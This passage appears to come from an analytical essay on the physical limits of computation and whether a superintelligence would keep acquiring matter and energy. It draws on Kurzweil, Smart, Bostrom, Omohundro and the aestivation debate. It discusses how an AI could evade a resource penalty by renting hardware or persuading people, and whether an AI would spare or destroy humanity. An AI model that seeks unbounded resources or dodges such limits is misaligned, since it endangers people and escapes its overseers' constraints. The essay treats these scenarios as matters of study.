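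The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the idea to computers. In the first chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicts that by 2100 machine intelligence will be "trillions of trillions of times more powerful" than unaided human intelligence. If this means 10²⁴ times the computation of one brain, and a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate), the total is 10³⁹ FLOP per second. Even at the Landauer bound, with only ten erasures per 8-bit FLOP, this would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, well over a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Unless software supplied much of the gain, Kurzweil's machines would need far more energy than people use now.

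Kurzweil expects expansion to follow miniaturisation. In the last of his six epochs, intelligence spreads through the universe. In *The technology of universal intelligence*, a 2003 interview for *What Is Enlightenment?*, he said that we will "saturate all of the matter and energy in our area of the universe".

The cosmologist John Barrow proposed measuring civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate, from genes and molecules down to elementary particles and the structure of space and time. The better-known *Kardashev scale* ranks them by how much energy they control, from a planet's to a galaxy's. A civilisation can advance on both scales at once, as the AI industry does when it makes smaller transistors and builds larger data centres.

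Smart, a futurist, prefers Barrow's scale and thinks the two directions eventually diverge. 33rd Square's *John Smart Talks Digital Twins, AI and STEM Compression* (2013) explains his central claim, that the most complex systems use less and less space, time, energy and matter (STEM) to create each new level of complexity. He thinks we are destined for "density, and dematerialization".

Nicholas (2012), in *The Transcension Hypothesis*, sets out the argument in more detail:

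1. New kinds of complexity have arisen in ever smaller places, from galaxies to stars, planets, cities and now computers.
2. Denser systems compute faster and more efficiently, so the trend should continue.
3. If the historical rate of miniaturisation holds, computing will reach its physical limits within 600 years, and only black holes will be denser.
4. Time runs more slowly near a black hole, so a civilisation there would see the rest of the universe speed up and would soon meet others as their black holes merged.

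This would explain why astronomers have found no aliens. Smart also uses it to predict that a civilisation would leak radio signals for only about 200 years and approach the density of a black hole some 400 years later. Planets with signs of life should therefore be rarer towards the inner, older part of the galaxy's habitable region. Nicholas reports that the radio telescopes then planned could survey too few stars to test the prediction about radio signals. Even if planets with signs of life did prove rarer in the inner region, there could be other reasons, such as more frequent exploding stars.

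The trend does not support the conclusion that advanced systems use few resources. Smart measures progress partly by the flow of energy through each unit of mass, which has risen. The Sun produces about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, a human brain uses about 14, and the one-kilogram machine draws 1,000. A denser system may need less matter for each task, but it can use more energy per kilogram, and we cannot infer from its density how many kilograms there will be. Smart writes that there is "little science today" to prove or disprove his wider belief that machine-based life is inevitable and will be more ethical than we are.

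### What greater efficiency does to the value of a kilogram

At the rated efficiency of NVIDIA's Rubin chip, the one-kilogram machine performs 9.7 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP per second, and a second machine with its own kilowatt would add the same again. If efficiency improved a millionfold, the second machine would add a million times as much, or 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.

If a system needs only a fixed amount of computation, the same improvement instead reduces the hardware it needs. The work of 30 gigawatts of AI data centres would then take 30 kilowatts, and the rest of the hardware would be surplus.

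Most goals probably lie between these extremes, with each further operation worth something but less than the last. Suppose a system has r kilograms of hardware, each performing e operations, so that its total computation is x = er. The value of another kilogram is e multiplied by the value of one more operation. If total value grows as the logarithm of x, one more operation is worth 1/x, and another kilogram is worth

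e × 1/(er) = 1/r

Efficiency cancels out. The table compares this case with others.

| How value grows with computation x | Effect of a millionfold efficiency gain on the value of an extra kilogram |
|---|---|
| In proportion to x | A million times higher |
| As √x | A thousand times higher |
| As log x | No change |
| As 1 − 1/x, which can never exceed 1 | A million times lower |

Efficiency can therefore substitute for matter only if value grows more slowly than the logarithm of computation. A system that valued its score on the general capability index described earlier, which rises with the logarithm of computation, would want the same amount of hardware however efficient it became. A system that valued the length of the tasks it could finish, which grew as roughly the 6.5th root of computation in the earlier example, would find an extra kilogram about eight times as valuable after the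 millionfold gain in efficiency.

### The rebound effect and AI's use of power

The rebound effect described earlier is the same problem in a market. Its size depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that energy accounts for the whole price of computation and that the elasticity, η, is constant. If efficiency improves by a factor of G:

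1. The price falls by a factor of G.
2. The amount of computation people buy rises by a factor of G^η.
3. Each unit takes 1/G as much energy, so total energy use changes by a factor of G^(η−1).

| Elasticity | Computation bought after a 100-fold efficiency gain | Total energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | One tenth |
| 1 | 100 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as much | 10 times as much |

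Total use rises only if the elasticity is above one. If it is exactly one, buyers spend the same amount whatever the price, which corresponds to the logarithm in the previous table.

Using less energy per operation is less likely to increase total energy use if energy is only part of the price. When electricity makes up a fifth of the cost, a 1% energy saving lowers the price by only 0.2%, so the price elasticity of demand must exceed five for total energy use to rise. New AI chips often reduce the hardware cost per operation as well, which makes a rise in energy use more likely.

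AI's recent record fits a large rebound. By the Epoch AI figures cited earlier, the computing speed behind leading training runs has grown about 2.8-fold a year, while efficiency has grown 1.4-fold. If efficiency had caused all the growth in computing speed by lowering the price, the elasticity of demand would be about three.

But companies might have bought much more hardware even if efficiency had not improved, because models became more useful and companies were spending heavily in the hope of future profits. The record therefore shows that better chips do not automatically reduce AI's power use, but it does not rule out that power use would have grown even faster without them.

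A superintelligence pursuing its own goal would face a choice similar to that of a customer in a market. If each operation took a hundredth of the matter and energy, it would use more of both in total only if it found more than a hundred times as many operations worth performing. Bostrom's list of uses, especially simulated lives and ever stronger defences, suggests that many goals would make its demand for computation highly elastic.

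### When components cannot get smaller

Efficiency gains have supplied part of AI's growth only because efficiency is still far from its limits. Computation now grows 2.8-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, so the power that computing uses doubles each year (2.8/1.4 = 2). If efficiency stopped improving and computation kept growing at the same rate, power use would have to grow 2.8-fold a year.

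If AI's power use started at 30 gigawatts and doubled every year, it would take 16 years to reach 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, which would warm the Earth by about one degree. At the faster rate, it would take less than 11 years. These are not forecasts, because growth could slow down. Software progress could also replace hardware growth for a time. Of the 32 orders of magnitude of progress that Forethought considers possible, it attributes 12 to software.

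Reversible computing would let efficiency keep improving beyond the Landauer bound. Omohundro (2007) lists reversible computation and atomically precise structures among the results of the drive for efficiency. But the speed of a reversible computer on a fixed power supply grows as the square root of its mass, so even a system that was as energy-efficient as possible would benefit from more mass.

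Smart proposes continuing to shrink computers below the size of atoms, though nobody knows how to build one that small. Because of quantum mechanics, confining a particle to a smaller space takes more energy. Confining an electron to the width of an atomic nucleus takes about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, ten billion times the Landauer bound at room temperature, although the machine would not have to turn that energy into heat.

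Greater density would also bring less benefit than Smart's argument requires. According to Seth Lloyd's analysis, compressing a kilogram of matter adds no operations per second and reduces its memory. A civilisation has to add mass to get more of either.

At the end of Smart's path, extra matter becomes more valuable. The Bekenstein bound on memory is proportional to energy times radius, and for a black hole both are proportional to mass, so the maximum memory grows as the square of the mass. A one-kilogram black hole could hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits and a two-kilogram one 1.5 × 10¹⁷. If black holes can compute, which is doubtful, a civilisation that used them would have a strong reason to gather as much matter as it could.

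### What would remove the motive to expand

The simplest way to avoid unlimited expansion is to give a system a goal it can finish. In Bostrom's example, a machine built to make 32 paperclips keeps acquiring resources only because nothing in its goal counts against checking the paperclips again. Suppose it estimates a one-in-a-million chance that a paperclip is faulty, and another check would find the fault half the time. The check then raises its chance of success by at most one in two million. If the goal also penalizes the resources used for a check by a millionth of the whole goal's value, the machine stops.

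LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a stronger exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. A penalty on resource use is hard to define well. If it covers only the hardware the system owns, the system can rent someone else's or persuade people to do the work. The penalty also has to outweigh the value of self-protection, since the system may still need to guard a goal it has already achieved.

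Expansion can lose more than it gains if it requires a war. Suppose two equally strong agents each control half of some territory, and a war would destroy 30% of its value. The winner would get the remaining 70%. With an even chance of winning, each agent expects 35% from fighting, but keeps 50% if neither attacks. Neither should attack unless its chance of winning exceeds 5 in 7, or about 71%.

Omohundro describes a subtler way that conflict wastes resources in the abstract of a talk on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2009). An agent on its own would tend to become compact and energy-efficient, but agents in conflict each try to become so complicated that their rivals waste resources on sensing and modelling them. He calls this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thinks the waste gives all sides a reason to make peace.

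The risk of losses in war protects strong agents better than weak ones, because an attacker that is almost certain to win easily has little to fear. Agents can take unclaimed matter in space without fighting, so the prospect of later conflict could push rivals to claim it sooner. Bostrom points out that a late starter may find nothing left to claim, and he admits that nobody fully understands how uncertainty about rivals would change a superintelligence's plans.

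Distance limits the value of expansion for some goals. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper on the far future of computing, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate that a message would take 326 million years to cross a civilisation spread over a supercluster of galaxies. Most of that territory would be of little use if the civilisation's goal depends on knowledge that all its parts share, but the delay would hardly matter if it values happiness or beauty wherever they occur.

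But a civilisation that wants to stay together can still bring matter home. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that one expanding at close to the speed of light could collect about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster. Bringing the matter home would use up more than 92% of the mass it reached, and the amount collected would fall by a factor of about 100 if it could not use thin gas and dark matter as fuel. Signal delay therefore limits the size of a single mind, but such a mind would still have reasons to collect matter.

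The last possibility is that more capability isn't worth much. If a machine can already solve every problem its goal presents, further computation is useless to it. A system whose goal is to find answers would then have no reason to acquire more matter, but one whose goal is to fill space with paperclips still would, because that goal uses matter directly and requires intelligence only to obtain it.

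### Would people be worth keeping?

A more hopeful argument is that a superintelligence short of energy might keep people alive to think for it, because the human brain is energy-efficient. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, a Rubin chip needs about 450 watts to match what a brain does on 20.

The comparison counts only the brain, but the whole human body uses about 100 watts, and people also need houses, farms and transport. In total, humanity uses about 2,500 watts per person, more than five times what the chip would need. People also sleep, take decades to train and cannot be copied.

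The advantage would shrink further as hardware improved. If chips reached Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the CMOS limit, the same computation would use about 3.4 watts, excluding memory. A superintelligence deciding whether to keep people would compare them with the best machine it could build from the same resources, and there is no reason to expect that machine to be as inefficient as today's machines.

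People might be useful in other ways, such as running power stations or making chips, so cooperating with them could be the best plan for a while. Bostrom replies that cooperation protects people only while it remains the best plan. If an agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, he writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Lasting safety would require a goal that values people for their own sake.

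A superintelligence would not have to value people very highly to spare the Earth. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a machine that controlled the solar system would lose very little by leaving it alone. A machine that gave no weight to people would have no reason to accept even that small loss, and the Earth would be its closest source of material when it started.

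### The case for waiting

Colder surroundings also allow more erasures without more matter. The Landauer bound is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase more bits when the surroundings are colder. A refrigerator doesn't help, since running it takes at least as much energy as the cold computer saves. But the universe is cooling by itself, and Sandberg and colleagues argue that a patient civilisation should store its energy and wait.

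The coldest surroundings available everywhere are the *cosmic background radiation*, the faint glow left over from the early universe. Its temperature is now about 2.7 kelvin and halves each time the universe doubles in width. It will eventually stop falling, because a universe whose expansion accelerates has a minimum temperature, which Sandberg and colleagues put at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The table shows how many bits the one-kilogram machine could erase with 1,000 joules, the energy supplied to it in one second.

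| Surroundings | Temperature | Bits erased with 1,000 joules, at most |
|---|---|---|
| A room on Earth | 300 K | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| Deep space today | 2.7 K | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Deep space in 270 billion years | 10⁻⁸ K | 10³⁴ |
| Deep space in 1.4 trillion years | 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 3.9 × 10⁵⁵ |

Once the universe reaches its final temperature, a joule will be able to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. The mass of the Earth, converted entirely to energy, could then erase more bits than the whole observable universe could now. Reversible computers would benefit too, because they still have to erase errors. A final temperature also gives the civilisation a reason to stop waiting. If the universe cooled forever, the civilisation could always compute more by waiting a little longer, so it would never compute anything.

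In practice the gain would be much smaller, because a computer's waste heat warms it. Sandberg and colleagues consider a computer as large as a supercluster. If it draws about 10¹⁰ watts, roughly the output of a large power station, it stays near 10⁻⁸ kelvin and can erase about 10⁹³ bits over 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years, provided that its atoms last that long. The gain over running at today's background temperature is then a factor of about 300 million. If protons decay after 10³³ years, the computer has to use its energy faster and runs hundreds of times hotter. (The paper gives 10⁸⁰ erasures for this case, but its figures for power and temperature imply about 10⁹⁰.) Running close to the final temperature would allow 10¹¹⁵ erasures, but the computer would need 100 quadrillion years to get rid of the heat from each one.

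They call this the *aestivation hypothesis*, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers, and offer it as another explanation for the absence of visible aliens. Stars lose only about 0.07% of their mass by shining, so a sleeping civilisation that could convert mass into energy need not put them out. Sandberg and colleagues recognise that a single civilisation that behaved differently could be visible and undermine the explanation, but suggest that a dominant civilisation might force others to behave the same way. Smart's hypothesis has the same weakness, since a few expanding civilisations could take most of the matter even if all the others turned inward.

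A civilisation with modest goals could avoid needing more matter by waiting, because its home planet might eventually be enough. Sandberg and colleagues consider this risky because a more expansive civilisation might arrive in the meantime. In their main scenario, the civilisation spreads out to secure raw materials before going dormant.

### Erasing bits without waiting

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel say they think this argument rests on a misreading of the Landauer bound. They explain that erasure uses up *negentropy*, the difference between a system's entropy and the maximum it could have at the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of data, whatever the temperature of deep space.

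Two kilograms of water make a simple example. One kilogram is at 350 kelvin and the other at 280.

1. An ideal heat engine runs on the temperature difference and powers the erasures.
2. The entropy removed from the computer's memory goes into the cooler water.
3. The process stops when both kilograms reach 315 kelvin. Their total energy is the same as before.
4. Each kilogram of water takes 4,184 joules to warm by one kelvin, so the water's entropy has risen by 4,184 × ln(315²/(350 × 280)), or 52 joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2 gives 5.4 × 10²⁴ erased bits.

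This would keep the one-kilogram machine running at its Landauer ceiling for about 16 seconds, whatever the background temperature. It also preserves the benefit of waiting, because the water still has all its energy, which a civilisation could exploit later when space is colder. If the civilisation left the two kilograms at different temperatures until then, it would gain exactly 5.4 × 10²⁴ more erasures at that point, so the total is the same either way.

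According to Bennett and colleagues, the argument for waiting assumes an energy store that can do a lot of work but can't absorb entropy, so the entropy can only go into space. The universe today is full of matter far from maximum entropy, including every hot star near a cold planet. They conclude that a civilisation can compute as much as it likes until it brings all the matter within reach to a single temperature.

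After that, a civilisation can erase more by waiting. If the matter is 100 times hotter than the background, their formula gives 94 units of erasure. If the civilisation waits until the background is ten times colder, it gets 992. A civilisation that used each small temperature difference as it appeared would gain almost nothing after the first round, because the yield of each step is proportional to the square of the drop in temperature.

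Even then, the civilisation could put off waiting for the universe to cool by acquiring more matter. It could build an insulated container around some of the background radiation, put its entropy there and recover the benefit of the cooling later. It could keep doing this as long as it found material for new containers, so even cold matter in perfect equilibrium, which is useless as a source of energy, would be worth having. Bennett and colleagues describe the cooling of the universe as an additional incentive to take control of as much of the universe as possible.

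Their rebuttal is sound for a civilisation that can move entropy around without waste. One with cruder machines would release much of its heat into space irreversibly, and it would still gain by delaying the computing that produces this heat. Both papers treat the background radiation as an unlimited heat sink with a falling temperature. Bennett and colleagues warn that a finite region of space may contain too little radiation for this to be accurate, in which case neither calculation would hold.
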